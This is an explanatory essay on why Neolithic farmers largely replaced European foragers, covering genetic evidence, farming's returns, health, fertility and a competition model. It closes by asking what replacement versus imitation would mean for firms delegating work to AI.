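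After 2500 BCE, newcomers' ancestry replaced most of the local ancestry. All 13 people sampled from the Bell Beaker period that followed owed 82 to 87 percent of their ancestry to newcomers of both sexes. Several centuries may separate these people from the earlier ones sampled, so the change could have been gradual. Nobody knows what caused it. The newcomers were mainly farmers, and they settled the river valleys and dunes that farmers had once avoided.

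Holding out against full farming for two and a half millennia therefore did not protect the wetland people. But farming might not have protected them either. They had been farming more intensively for about five centuries when the newcomers arrived, and Bell Beaker migrants also largely replaced the people of Britain, who had farmed for far longer. The British case fits poorly with the rule that a group must adopt or lose its resources, because farmers there had adopted and lost anyway. The migrants to Britain drew some 12 to 19 percent of their ancestry from the wetland communities, so a little of the Dutch foragers' ancestry reached Britain with the people who had largely replaced them at home.

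### The Baltic

Foragers east of the Baltic Sea took up pottery but not farming. In *The genetic prehistory of the Baltic Sea region*, Mittnik, Wang and colleagues (2018) analysed DNA from 38 ancient people from the eastern Baltic, northwestern Russia and Sweden. Ten were pottery-making foragers of the Narva culture, in Lithuania and Estonia. None of the ten showed any sign of ancestry from Europe's farmers, even though some lived more than a thousand years after farming had reached central Europe.

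Archaeologists often call these potters "Neolithic", which can cause confusion because the word elsewhere implies farming. According to Mittnik and colleagues, migrants from the steppe began the Baltic's shift to farming and herding around 3000 BCE. Their results do not support the claim in *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* that Baltic foragers adopted farming without much ancestry from farmers.

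Farming reached the southeastern Baltic late and in stages. According to *Diet, cuisine and consumption practices of the first farmers*, domestic animals appeared there between about 2900 and 2400 BCE, some 1,500 to 2,500 years after farming had reached the regions just to the south. Crops followed only around 1300 BCE. The north was poor country for crops and livestock, and its forests and waters were full of food, which easily explains the delay but makes it harder to explain why farming came at all.

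Farther north, many foragers did not copy the herders. *Parallel worlds and mixed economies* examined food residues in pots and the chemistry of human bones from the northeastern Baltic in the third millennium BCE. Local foragers kept eating wild food and showed no sign of farming, although Corded Ware people who farmed or herded lived in the same region for nearly a thousand years. Two of the forager sites have yielded DNA, which shows that the people there also had forager ancestry.

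Mittnik and colleagues found that people of the Baltic Bronze Age were genetically closer to the old foragers than the first herders had been, which means that foragers or their descendants had joined the farming population in large numbers. Present-day people in the eastern Baltic have more western European forager ancestry than anyone else in Europe. We don't know whether the foragers joined willingly, but by then they had seen their neighbours keep animals for centuries.

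### Foragers who outlasted farmers

Farming sometimes declined in Scandinavia. Farmers of the Funnelbeaker culture had reached southern Sweden by about 4000 BCE, but from about 3300 BCE, settlements in eastern central Sweden increasingly clustered along the coast, where people lived mainly from the sea. Archaeologists call these coastal people the Pitted Ware culture. Their early pots resemble those of the Funnelbeaker farmers.

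Mittnik and colleagues estimate from DNA that Pitted Ware people had about 74 percent Scandinavian forager ancestry and 26 percent farmer ancestry. Most of the Pitted Ware people's ancestors were probably foragers who had never given up foraging, and who spread along coasts where farmers had settled thinly or moved away. Other ancestors were farmers, and their families did return to foraging. A region can therefore switch between farming and foraging without many of its people changing how they live.

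The best evidence comes from Gotland, a Swedish island in the Baltic, where separate populations of farmers and foragers shared the island from about 3300 to 2800 BCE. *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers* (Fraser, Sanchez-Quinto and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that they were separate by comparing 19 Pitted Ware foragers with six farmers from the island's only known megalithic tomb. Archaeologists had long suspected that a single population farmed in some seasons and fished in others.

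The foragers could be modelled as having 31 to 36 percent of their ancestry from people like the farmers. Most of this mixing had happened before the Pitted Ware culture reached Gotland. Five of the 19 foragers had more recent farmer ancestry, which they could have acquired on the island, but Fraser and colleagues found no forager and farmer who were even distantly related. The lack of relatives is only weak evidence that the groups avoided each other, because the sample included just six farmers, all from one family tomb.

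After about 2700 BCE only the foragers' culture remained on Gotland. Researchers have not agreed on why the farmers' culture ended. The parents of one boy in the tomb were probably first cousins, which may be a sign that the community was isolated. Fraser and colleagues also found traces of plague, but in both a farmer woman and a Pitted Ware man, so plague alone does not explain why one culture outlasted the other.

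Grindstones and the bones of domestic animals appear at Pitted Ware sites on Gotland mainly after the farmers' culture had ended. If the foragers were then growing or herding some of their food, they had started when no farmers remained on the island to compete with them. On the Swedish mainland, some Pitted Ware groups may have learned to cultivate from Funnelbeaker farmers while both lived there. The Pitted Ware culture ended around 2300 BCE.

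### Northwest Africa

Around 5400 BCE, people at Kaf Taht el-Ghar, a Moroccan cave near the Strait of Gibraltar, were growing cereals, keeping animals and making pottery in a Mediterranean style. *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* (Simões, Günther and colleagues, 2023) reports the genomes of nine people from four Moroccan sites, including four of these farmers. About 72 percent of the four farmers' ancestry came from Anatolian farmers and 10 percent from European foragers, a mixture typical of Iberia's early farmers, and the remaining 18 percent was local. Farmers had evidently crossed the sea from Spain and had children with some of the local people.

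Farther inland, at Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa, people had similar pottery and at least some barley by about 5100 BCE, but almost all their ancestry came from foragers who had lived in the region for at least eight thousand years. Simões and colleagues conclude that these locals learned from the migrants and lived near them for at least 300 years without taking in any of their genes, while the migrants did absorb local ancestry.

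*High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* (Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues, 2025) weakens the second half of this conclusion. It found about 5 percent European farmer ancestry in one person from Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa and about 10 percent in another. Both lived some 200 years later than the other people sampled there. The locals therefore did mix with farmers, but slowly, and only after taking up pottery and cereals.

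People in Tunisia and Algeria, in the eastern Maghreb, changed even less. Lipson and colleagues sequenced nine people from the region, including five from the Tunisian site of Doukanet el Khoutifa. Around 5000 BCE, people there kept sheep or goats and a few cattle, but excavators have found no domestic plants. They still ate land snails, made the same kinds of stone tools and removed some of their teeth, as the region's foragers had done for generations. The two people with the most local ancestry had about 92 percent, and the other 8 percent fits descent from European farmers. Three others had about 76 percent local ancestry, with most of the rest from the Levant.

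The livestock probably came from the Levant, but the ancestry of the person who was 92 percent local fits a mixture with European farmers, not with Levantine people. If that holds for others of the same date, the animals reached Tunisia before Levantine herders did, passing from one group to the next. This would be selective imitation. The foragers took the part of farming that suited them and left the rest, apparently with no large farming population nearby to pressure them.

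### What the exceptions share

| Region | What local foragers took up | Local or forager ancestry | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Anatolia | Farming | 65–90% | Ancestry still mostly local 2,000 years later |
| West Anatolia | Settled life and cereals, then full farming | 28–53% in most farming villages | No unmixed locals in the sample after 6500 BCE |
| Lower Rhine and Meuse | Some crops and animals | 40–50% | Newcomers supply 82–87% of ancestry after 2500 BCE |
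| Eastern Baltic | Pottery | No farmer ancestry detected | Herders arrive, then forager ancestry recovers |
| Gotland | Little until the farmers' culture had ended | About 65–70% | Culture ends around 2300 BCE |
| Inland Morocco | Pottery and cereals | 90–100% | Mixing with European and Levantine newcomers |
| Tunisia | Livestock without crops | 76–92% | Levantine ancestry increases |

Abundant wild food is the most obvious thing that several of these places had in common, but it was not enough by itself to protect foragers. Denmark's Ertebølle foragers had plenty of seafood and still lost their land and disappeared within a few generations of farmers' arrival. Familiarity with farmers' food did not prevent this either. *The impact of farming on prehistoric culinary practices throughout Northern Europe* reports that foragers in Denmark and northern Germany probably obtained dairy products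 by exchange before anyone there kept domestic animals.

Farmland quality better distinguishes Denmark from the exceptions. Farmers wanted Danish soil, but for a long time they had little use for Dutch peat bogs, the forests of the eastern Baltic or, perhaps, the drier country south of the first Moroccan farms. But whether land is poor depends on what farmers know how to do. People were ploughing in the Netherlands by about 3000 BCE, and Bell Beaker farmers later settled the wetlands. The explanation would also be circular if the only evidence that land was poor were that farmers stayed away, so it needs independent evidence from soils and climate.

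Natural barriers seem to have mattered less. Farmers crossed the sea to Gotland and Morocco. People had crossed between Europe and Tunisia even before farming, since a person who lived at Djebba around 6000 BCE had about 6 percent European forager ancestry. West Anatolia had no serious natural barrier, yet it had no farming villages for a very long time.

Foragers partly adopted farming in most of these cases, but not in the northeastern Baltic, where their diet shows no trace of anything taken from the herders. Partial adoption may have helped foragers survive, because a few animals or a barley plot insure against a bad season without requiring anyone to move. Or it may simply be what people do where farming works only moderately well, which would leave the same remains.

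None of these features explains why foragers took up farming in Anatolia or the Fertile Crescent, where the land suited farming well. Timing probably made the difference, because crops and herds were still developing and foragers could take up one practice at a time over many generations. The farmers who later entered central Europe brought a fully developed set of crops and animals and multiplied quickly on open land, so the foragers they met had much less time to learn.

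### Which groups left evidence

The surviving cases may make the foragers' prospects look better than they were, because long-lived communities leave more skeletons than short-lived ones. Suppose that farmers met 100 forager groups of equal size, and that 90 disappeared after 50 years while 10 lasted for 1,000. The short-lived groups would account for 90 × 50 = 4,500 group-years and the long-lived ones for 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. If every group buried its dead at the same rate, the long-lived groups would leave about 69 percent of the skeletons despite being only 10 percent of the groups, so an archaeologist who counted skeletons would overestimate how often groups survived.

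Soils and burial customs also distort the sample. People in late Neolithic Britain cremated their dead, which destroys DNA. In the sandy Dutch uplands, the soil has dissolved skeletons that might have shown what happened when farmers and foragers wanted the same land. The missing evidence could equally be of groups that persisted or groups that disappeared.

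## Why farmers outgrew foragers, and whether farming made life worse

Foragers in the Dutch wetlands and around the Baltic did without full farming for centuries, so they may have thought it wasn't worth adopting. They could have been right, and farmers could still have outgrown them. A way of life can spread if its followers raise more surviving children than their neighbours, even if they also work longer, eat worse and fall ill more often.

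Suppose forager couples raise an average of 2.0 children to adulthood and farming couples raise 2.4. The forager population stays level, while the farmer population grows by a fifth each generation and about sixfold in ten generations. This calculation doesn't depend on whether farmers had better lives. To judge that, we need separate evidence on how much food people got for an hour's work and on their health and leisure.

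### Food per hour of work

Farmers get more food than foragers from a given area of land, but people with plenty of land care more about what they get for an hour's work. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, Bowles (2011) estimated that growing cereals with hand tools yields about 1,041 kilocalories an hour, compared with 1,662 for foraging. He used data on 15 cereal crops and five foraging populations, nearly all from recent times, and excluded anyone with motor vehicles or guns.

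The estimate includes the time spent growing grain that is never eaten and processing the rest. Suppose a farmer harvests one kilogram of grain per hour in the field, and three-quarters of it is edible, at 3,500 kilocalories per edible kilogram. Each harvested kilogram then provides 2,625 kilocalories. Because rot, pests and next year's seed take part of the crop, each kilogram that reaches the kitchen may take 1.25 hours in the field, and husking and grinding it may take another hour. The return is then 2,625 / 2.25, or about 1,170 kilocalories per hour of work.

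Recent farmers are an imperfect guide to the first ones, but most of the known biases make early farming look better than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and much better crops. Only 46 percent of a harvest of wild einkorn, an early wheat, is edible, compared with 76 percent for modern domesticated einkorn. Bowles thinks the edible share of early harvests may have been two-thirds of his modern figures, which would lower the farmers' return to about 700 kilocalories an hour. Recent foragers also live mostly on land that farmers did not want. The main bias in the other direction is that the first farmers had more land to choose from, so Bowles raised the farming returns by 8 percent.

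The size of the gap is uncertain because the five foraging populations differ widely. The probability that chance alone would produce such a gap ranges from well under 1 percent to about 8 percent, depending on the statistical test. The estimate also covers only cereals. The farmers who entered Europe kept animals too, and they grew crops that people had been improving for some three thousand years. Bowles's figures are therefore better evidence about the first farmers of the Fertile Crescent than about the farmers whom Europe's foragers met.

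A little farming could be worthwhile even if its average return was low. Suppose a forager family works 30 hours a week, spending 20 hours on game and nuts, which bring in 2,000 kilocalories an hour, and 10 hours gathering small seeds, which bring in 800. If growing barley yields 1,000, the family gains by replacing the seed gathering with barley, but if it also gave up game and nuts, it would lose half its food from those 20 hours. This fits the many communities that farmed on the side, but makes full reliance on farming harder to explain unless wild food became scarce. *Spread of the cycles*, a 2024 review, argues that foraging brings in less for each extra hour as population rises, so some farming should become worthwhile above a certain population density.

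### Risk and storage

A farmer who depends on two crops is more exposed to a bad year than a forager who eats many wild species. To estimate this risk, Bowles combined estimates of maize harvests in Colorado between 600 and 1300 CE with data on how many children survived in Kenyan farming families with more or less land. He calculated that a variable food supply harms farmers as much as losing 8 percent of a steady one, and foragers as much as losing 2 percent. Accounting for both this risk and the wait for a crop lowers his estimate of farming's return from 63 to 58 percent of foraging's.

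The economist Andrea Matranga has argued that storage made the food supply steadier. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) cites Matranga's finding that rainfall and temperature began to vary more between seasons at the end of the last ice age, which made stored food more valuable. Bowles doubts that storing grain from year to year helped much, because theft, pests and rot would roughly cancel the benefit.

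Matranga and Bowles write about different risks, so both could be right. Grain that lasts until the next harvest can feed a family through a hungry season even if it can't protect them from two bad harvests in a row. A family might sensibly accept less food on average in return for having some every month. But foragers could also settle and store wild food, so this benefit did not always require farming.

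### Leisure

In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers "the original affluent society", and he later argued that they needed to work only two to four hours a day. Comparing whole societies is a poor test of this claim because societies differ in much more than how they get food. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta hunter-gatherers* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, 2019) instead compared ten camps of one people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. Four times a day, the researchers noted what each of 359 people was doing. Adults spent about 35 percent of daylight hours at leisure.

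Farming and other non-foraging jobs made up between 0 and 80 percent of the work people did outside camp. From the low end of this range to the high end, leisure fell by about 15 percentage points. Women's leisure fell by about 22 points, while men's fell by 7, a drop small enough to be due to chance. If early farming had similar effects, men and women in the same band may have had different reasons to welcome or resist it.

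The comparison with early farming is loose, as Dyble and colleagues acknowledge. Few Agta own rice fields, so most of their farm work is on other people's land. The foragers' leisure also depends partly on farmers, because Agta trade about half of their meat and fish for rice and other goods. A kilogram of fish trades for about a kilogram of rice, which has about 3.5 times as many calories. Foragers without farming neighbours could not have saved work in this way.

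Sahlins's figure also leaves out much of the work that people do at home. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, a comparison of many societies, puts men's total work at about 45 hours a week where people produce mainly for themselves and 55 hours where they work entirely for the market. Women work nearly 55 hours in both. These figures compare societies by their involvement in markets rather than by whether they farm, but they suggest that people without markets, including foragers, were not idle.

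### Health and height

Skeletons from many regions suggest that the first farmers were shorter and less healthy than earlier foragers. In Europe, part of the height difference might be genetic, because the farmers were largely a different population. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) therefore compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to earlier foragers, people of the farming period were about 3.8 cm shorter than expected. Adjusting for overall ancestry as well reduced the gap to about 2.8 cm, which could be due to chance.

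Farmers could have been shorter than foragers without having less to eat, because a child who uses energy to fight infection has less left for growth. In New Scientist (2011), Bowles suggested that early farmers' poor health may have come from living close to one another and their animals rather than from a worse way of getting food. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) considers whether farmers could have eaten more to make up for the energy used to fight infection, but notes that today's subsistence farmers work fairly hard and have some of the highest rates of child malnutrition in the world.

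Signs of disease on bones are harder to interpret than height. Many illnesses mark the skeleton only if the person lives with them for months or years. A forager child who died of a fever within a week would leave healthy-looking bones, while a farmer who survived a long childhood illness might carry its marks for life. More marks on farmers' bones could therefore mean either that farmers were ill more often or that they survived illness more often.

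Life as a forager was also dangerous. Page and French (2020), in *Reconstructing prehistoric demography*, report that only about half of children in recent forager populations live to 15, and that the median life expectancy at birth is about 26 years. They warn against projecting such figures into the past because the populations are small, people forget births and deaths, and many do not know their own age. Conditions also vary so much that life expectancy at birth ranges from 16 to 50 years.

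### More births and more child deaths

Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, found that Agta women who settled down or grew crops had more children at a given age. These extra births left them with more surviving children in total, even though child mortality was about 63 percent higher in permanent camps than in temporary ones. Blood tests on 345 people also showed that infections with viruses and parasitic worms rose as camps became more settled.

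A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose mobile mothers have six children each and lose 25 percent of them, while settled mothers have eight each and lose 41 percent. Mobile mothers then raise an average of 4.5 children and settled mothers 4.7. The settled population grows faster, even though its mothers lose an average of 3.3 children each instead of 1.5.

One likely reason for the extra births is that settled mothers don't have to carry small children from camp to camp. Davison and colleagues note that births among the mobile !Kung of southern Africa are usually three to five years apart. Because settling alone may raise fertility, a fishing people with permanent villages might have had some of the same population growth without farming.

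*Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (2024) qualifies the usual view that farming peoples have more children. Using data on 10,250 women from 27 societies, Page, Ringen and colleagues estimated lifetime fertility at 4.6 children in forager societies, 5.6 in societies with simple farming and 4.1 in those with intensive farming. The ranges overlapped so much that the type of society was a poor predictor of fertility. Individual women who farmed more did tend to have more children, by about a third of a child for a typical difference (one standard deviation) in how much they farmed, but this pattern did not hold everywhere. Schooling and paid work, which go with smaller families, have also changed all these societies, and the study counted births rather than surviving children.

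Burials and counts of dated sites indicate that early farmers' numbers rose after farming began, which is the best reason to think they outgrew foragers. The Agta show how that growth could have happened while health got worse, but they do not establish that early farming mothers faced the same trade-off.

### Why farming needed property rules

If early farming yielded less per hour of work than foraging, why did anyone start? Hunger doesn't obviously explain it. Bowles and Choi point out that population in the Levant had been level or falling for almost eight centuries before farming, and that the climate was becoming better for plants. Foragers knew that plants grow from seed, but Bowles and Choi propose that most of them lacked the property rules that make farming worthwhile.

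About half a century ago, two men of the Batek, a forager people in Malaysia, planted rice in their group's territory. Other members harvested it and shared it with everyone, as the Batek customarily did with any large amount of food. The two men gave up farming. Sharing like this reduces the incentive to farm. If a man spends 100 hours on a crop worth 100,000 kilocalories and his camp of 25 shares it equally, he keeps 4,000 kilocalories, or 40 for each hour of work.

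One person cannot solve this problem alone, because a claim to a field is worth little unless most other people respect it. Bowles and Choi model this as a game in which people may fight over goods, give way, or keep their own possessions and leave other people's alone. Respect for property can last once enough people practise it and it is clear who holds what. Ownership is clearer for a barley plot or a penned goat than for a deer in the forest, so farming strengthens property, which in turn makes farming more worthwhile. Farming could therefore begin among settled foragers who already owned houses and stores, even if it did not yield more food per hour of work.

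Bowles and Choi support this with data on 870 small-scale societies. About 46 percent get at most 15 percent or at least 85 percent of their food from farming and herding, while 21 percent get between 35 and 65 percent. An even spread would put 30 percent of societies in each group, so mixed economies are less common than the extremes, but not rare. Australia is more persuasive evidence. Its people lived by foraging on good farmland until Europeans arrived, although they had borrowed other technologies from farmers to the north.

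The theory has a problem with timing, because chance changes in behaviour would take an extremely long time to add up to a new custom in a village of a hundred families. Bowles and Choi suggest that villagers in southwest Asia may instead have agreed on new rules.

They set out to explain how farming began, not how it spread, but a forager who learned about farming from neighbours would have met the same obstacle, because a family could not easily farm while its band shared all large harvests. The family had to persuade the band to change its rules, or leave and join the farmers. This may help explain why so few foragers joined the farming population in Europe, even if many liked the idea and the farmers would have accepted them.

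### A model of two competing populations

Faster growth threatens the neighbours only if the two populations compete. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, model this with a pair of equations that ecologists use for competing species. The yearly change in the number of foragers, *H*, is

d*H*/d*t* = *γ*ʰ × *H* × (1 − *H*/*K*ʰ) − *δ*ʰ × *H* × *F*,

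and the yearly change in the number of farmers, *F*, is

d*F*/d*t* = (*γ*ᶠ + *μ*) × *F* × (1 − *F*/*K*ᶠ) + *η* × *δ*ʰ × *H* × *F* − *δ*ᶠ × *H* × *F*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *γ*ʰ, *γ*ᶠ | Yearly growth rates of foragers and farmers when they have plenty of room |
| *K*ʰ, *K*ᶠ | Carrying capacities for foragers and farmers |
| *μ* | Extra growth from farmers who migrate into the region |
| *δ*ʰ | Rate at which contact with farmers removes foragers |
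| *δ*ᶠ | Rate at which contact with foragers removes farmers |
| *η* | Number of foragers who become farmers, as a fraction of those removed |

The first term in each equation is ordinary growth, which slows as the population nears its carrying capacity. The *H* × *F* terms are the effects of contact, which are largest when both populations are large.

Both populations can last if each would recover from very low numbers while the other filled the region. For the foragers, this requires

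*γ*ʰ > *δ*ʰ × *K*ᶠ,

which means that a few foragers must multiply faster than a full population of farmers removes them. If foragers can grow by 1 percent a year and farmers remove 2 percent a year, the foragers die out. If farmers remove only half a percent, the foragers survive at about half their original number. The farmers' condition is

*γ*ᶠ + *μ* + *η* × *δ*ʰ × *K*ʰ > *δ*ᶠ × *K*ʰ.

If only one population meets its condition, that population survives alone. If neither does, the outcome depends on their starting numbers.

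In one set of calculations, Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues assumed that foragers could grow by 1.5 percent a year and farmers by 2 percent, and found that the two would coexist if *δ*ʰ was below about 0.01 and *δ*ᶠ below about 0.02. The limit for *δ*ʰ fits a region that can hold 1.5 times as many farmers as foragers. If the region could hold 20 times as many, as in the models of Europe's ancestry, the limit would be about 13 times lower. So foragers can disappear where farmers live very densely, even if each farmer does them little harm.

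### How long foragers lasted in three regions

Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues applied the model to eastern Iberia, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu, each about 50,000 km². They counted radiocarbon dates from forager and farmer sites as a rough measure of how many people foraged and how many farmed. They then ran the model with many combinations of parameters and kept those that best reproduced the rise and fall in the number of dates. In all three regions, the best-fitting runs began with about one farmer for every seven foragers.

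| Region | Radiocarbon dates | Mean years until farmers outnumber foragers (95% interval) | Mean years until foragers vanish (95% interval) | Runs in which foragers vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 69 | 175 (137–213) | 341 (262–424) | 97.8% |
| Denmark | 102 | 458 (387–527) | 735 (669–795) | 44.6% |
| Kyushu | 58 | 417 (315–513) | 523 (389–651) | 100% |

The mean for Denmark is probably too low. In more than half of the Danish runs, some foragers remained when the study period ended after about 800 years, so they would have vanished later or not at all.

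Even 735 years seems hard to reconcile with the abrupt change in ancestry and diet around 3900 BCE. This may be partly because the model's count begins 100 years before the earliest date for farming, which could be well before most farmers came. Some people may also have kept hunting and fishing at old sites after the population as a whole had changed. The number of years until "foragers vanish" therefore doesn't measure how long any particular community survived.

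The parameters are much less certain than the timings, because many combinations of growth, migration and loss fit the same dates. The researchers also built replacement into the three case studies by considering only outcomes in which farmers survive long term. They capped *η* at 0.3, so conversions could equal at most 30 percent of the foragers removed. The results can therefore indicate how fast foraging declined, but they are not a fair test of whether most foragers took up farming.

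Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues call *δ*ʰ "mortality", but it includes everyone the region's forager population lost through contact. A family that moved to the mountains counts the same as one that starved or died in a raid.

### Violence, disease and lost hunting land

Mass graves provide the most dramatic evidence of violence in early farming Europe. At Talheim in southwestern Germany, a pit from around 5000 BCE held 34 people, many with head wounds that match the stone adzes farmers used. The victims were also farmers, so the grave is evidence that farmers massacred one another, not that they drove out foragers. Vittrup Man was of forager descent and died violently, but more than five centuries after farming reached Denmark.

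Farmers would have had advantages in a fight. Bowles suggests that they had reason to arm themselves because their stores and livestock were worth stealing, and that they could then use their greater numbers to take their neighbours' land. This is plausible, but the argument is based on incentives rather than recorded attacks.

The evidence on disease is also indirect. Infections among settled Agta make it likely that early farming villages were unhealthy, and farmers could have passed new diseases to foragers who had less resistance. But most fatal infections leave no trace on bone, and few forager skeletons survive from the period of first contact. Plague DNA from Gotland does show that the disease infected both farmers and foragers there. An epidemic could also have hit crowded villages harder than scattered camps and given the foragers a respite.

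Farmers' fields alone cannot have taken much hunting ground. Bowles and Choi cite an estimate that one hectare of early European wheat could supply more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needed, so a family needed at most 1.5 hectares. At the density LaPolice and colleagues assumed, there were nearly 400 hectares of land per farming family, and wheat would have covered less than half a percent of that land.

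Foragers could still have lost much of their food. In comparable forager societies, a family of five uses about 60 km², and some parts of that area matter far more than others. If farmers settled the best riverbank, grazed cattle in the clearings or hunted the same deer, the surrounding forest would have done little to make up for the loss. Pollen from Lake Højby in Denmark also shows that farmers could clear far more land than they needed for wheat. Lost land has the best direct evidence of the three causes, although we can't tell from the pollen how many foragers went hungry as a result.

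### Reason to refuse, and the means to do it

Many foragers had good reason to refuse full-time farming, which probably meant more illness and, at least at first, more work for each meal. That reason was strongest where fish and game were plentiful, and weaker for Europe's later foragers, who met farmers whose crops and herds had improved. Not everyone would have weighed the costs the same way. A couple who wanted many children might have accepted the extra work and illness, and a woman facing longer days in the fields might have disagreed with her husband about whether to farm.

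A forager could usually act on such reasons for a lifetime. If Denmark's foragers declined steadily to 1 percent of their original number over 735 years, they would have lost about one person in seven per generation. The same decline over 341 years in eastern Iberia would have meant losing more than one in four per generation. In Denmark, at least, people in one camp could have found the decline hard to notice, and it could have continued without anyone giving up foraging.

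Refusing farming as a group was harder, because foragers could not stop their neighbours from having more children. They could keep their way of life if farmers had little use for their land, as in the Dutch wetlands, or if they could defend that land. Settling at a rich fishing ground might also have made their own population grow faster. Where none of this was possible, being right about farming's drawbacks did not help them, because each new generation of farmers needed more land, whether or not farming had made the farmers' own lives better.

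## What replacement would imply for AI adoption

In most of Europe, the farmers' descendants replaced the foragers. If the same thing happened everywhere farming spread, farming would have become nearly universal because farmers' populations grew faster than everyone else's, even though few foragers chose to take it up.

Replacement would support the prediction that delegation to AI could become nearly universal even if most of today's firms and governments never agree to it. It would not support the claim that competition changes the minds of the unwilling, because under replacement most foragers never farmed. They kept foraging, in smaller numbers or on poorer land, until their lines died out. A bank manager who says the bank must delegate because its rivals do is describing imitation under pressure, which replacement is not a precedent for.

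Economists could distinguish replacement from imitation by following individual firms. Suppose delegating firms' share of an industry's output rises from 10 to 30 percent. The firms that delegated at the start have grown from 10 to 14 percent, and new firms that delegated from their first day have another 3 percent. Replacement then accounts for 7 of the 20 points, and imitation by existing firms that switched accounts for the other 13. Economists couldn't work out this split from the industry's totals alone, just as archaeologists couldn't tell replacement from imitation if they had dates for the first farming but no DNA.

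### Four conditions

Farmers could replace foragers because four things were true together:

1. The two groups stayed different for many generations.
2. People mostly learned to farm from their own parents, inside the farming group.
3. Both groups needed the same limited resource, which was land.
4. The farming population grew faster.

If either of the first two conditions fails, foragers become farmers and the process turns into imitation. If the fourth fails, the farmers' share doesn't rise. If the third fails, their share still rises, but the number of foragers need not fall.

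### How long replacement takes

Let *s* be the growth gap, meaning adopters' yearly growth rate minus everyone else's. The ratio of adopters to others then grows by a factor of e^(*st*) in *t* years. At a share of 1 percent this ratio is 1 to 99, and at 99 percent it is 99 to 1, so it has to multiply by 99 × 99 = 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, and the time required is therefore

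*t* ≈ 9.2 / *s*.

| Growth gap per year | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80 | 153 | 306 |
| 10% | 24 | 46 | 92 |
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 18 |

Three percent is roughly how fast early farmers could multiply on open land, so the first row describes farmers beside a forager population that stays level. Most advantages a firm might get from delegating would have to be much larger than three percent, or last for centuries, to matter through growth alone.

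Whether an advantage compounds also matters more than its size. Suppose delegation cuts a firm's costs by a tenth, once. The firm may lower its prices and go from 1 percent of the market to 2, but after that it grows no faster than its rivals. An advantage compounds if the firm can use each year's gain to grow more the next year. A firm that earns five percentage points more on its capital than its rivals, and reinvests all of it, has a growth gap of about 5 percent and would need some 184 years to go from 1 percent of the market to 99. A gap of 50 percent is plausible only if the usual limit on growth is removed. That limit may be hiring and training managers, and a firm whose managers were AI systems could open a hundred branches as soon as it had the money and the computing power.

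The advantage must also be hard to copy. Suppose adopters have a growth gap of 50 percent, but all their rivals copy them after three years. By then the adopters' own growth has raised their share from 1 percent to a little over 4 percent. The remaining 96 points come from imitation. A very large and visible advantage is therefore unlikely to cause replacement, since it gives everyone else the strongest reason to copy.

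New firms can also replace old ones without a growth gap between them. If 8 percent of an industry's firms close each year for ordinary reasons unrelated to AI, and every firm that takes their place delegates to AI from the start, half of the old firms will be gone in about eight years and 99 percent in about 55.

### Firms

Firms close often enough for replacement to be possible. In the United States, about half of new businesses close within five years, but most of them are small and they close for many reasons. A closure is evidence that firms are being replaced, as foragers were by farmers, only if the firm lost its customers to rivals that delegate work to AI.

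Transmission within the group is the condition that firms fit worst. A firm passes its routines on to new staff and new branches, but people take those routines with them when they change jobs, and one supplier may sell the same AI system to a whole industry. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that companies often release products that recombine other companies' ideas, and that natural selection has less effect when innovations pass freely between lineages. Hendrycks (2023) gives an example in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, although he uses it to show that selection works outside biology. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for browsers such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft issued the last version of Explorer in 2022 and turned to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design largely replaced Explorer's,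 but Microsoft survived by imitating it.

Differences between firms may last longer where AI is useful only in combination with something slow to build, because a rival can buy the same system quickly but may still need years to reorganise around it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in the workplace, reports that the earliest adopters among US public companies were larger and more highly valued than average, and relied more on intangible assets, such as software and know-how. Such firms may be better at working out where AI is useful.

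The same finding makes growth comparisons hard to interpret, because firms that were already doing well would probably have grown faster anyway. Ellison (2026) describes a study of 21,599 US firms by the Ramp Economics Lab and Revelio Labs, in which heavy spenders on AI increased their headcount by 10.2 percent in the two years after adoption. Even if other firms had not grown and AI had caused the whole difference, the growth gap would be just under 5 percent a year, and replacement would take about 190 years to raise adoption from 1 to 99 percent. Headcount could understate the gap, since a firm that replaces workers with AI may sell more while employing fewer people.

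Executives' reports suggest that the gap has been small so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years, although they expected sizable effects in the next three. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and did find gains in labour productivity, which varied by sector. These surveys partly cover AI systems that could do much less than today's, so they are a poor guide to the gap five years from now.

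In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) warns that studies can reach different conclusions because they measure different things, such as AI invention, AI use, or investors' views of AI. For example, *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (David, de Souza and Schommer, 2026) links AI patents to significant stock market responses, which is evidence about firms that invent AI rather than firms that delegate work to it.

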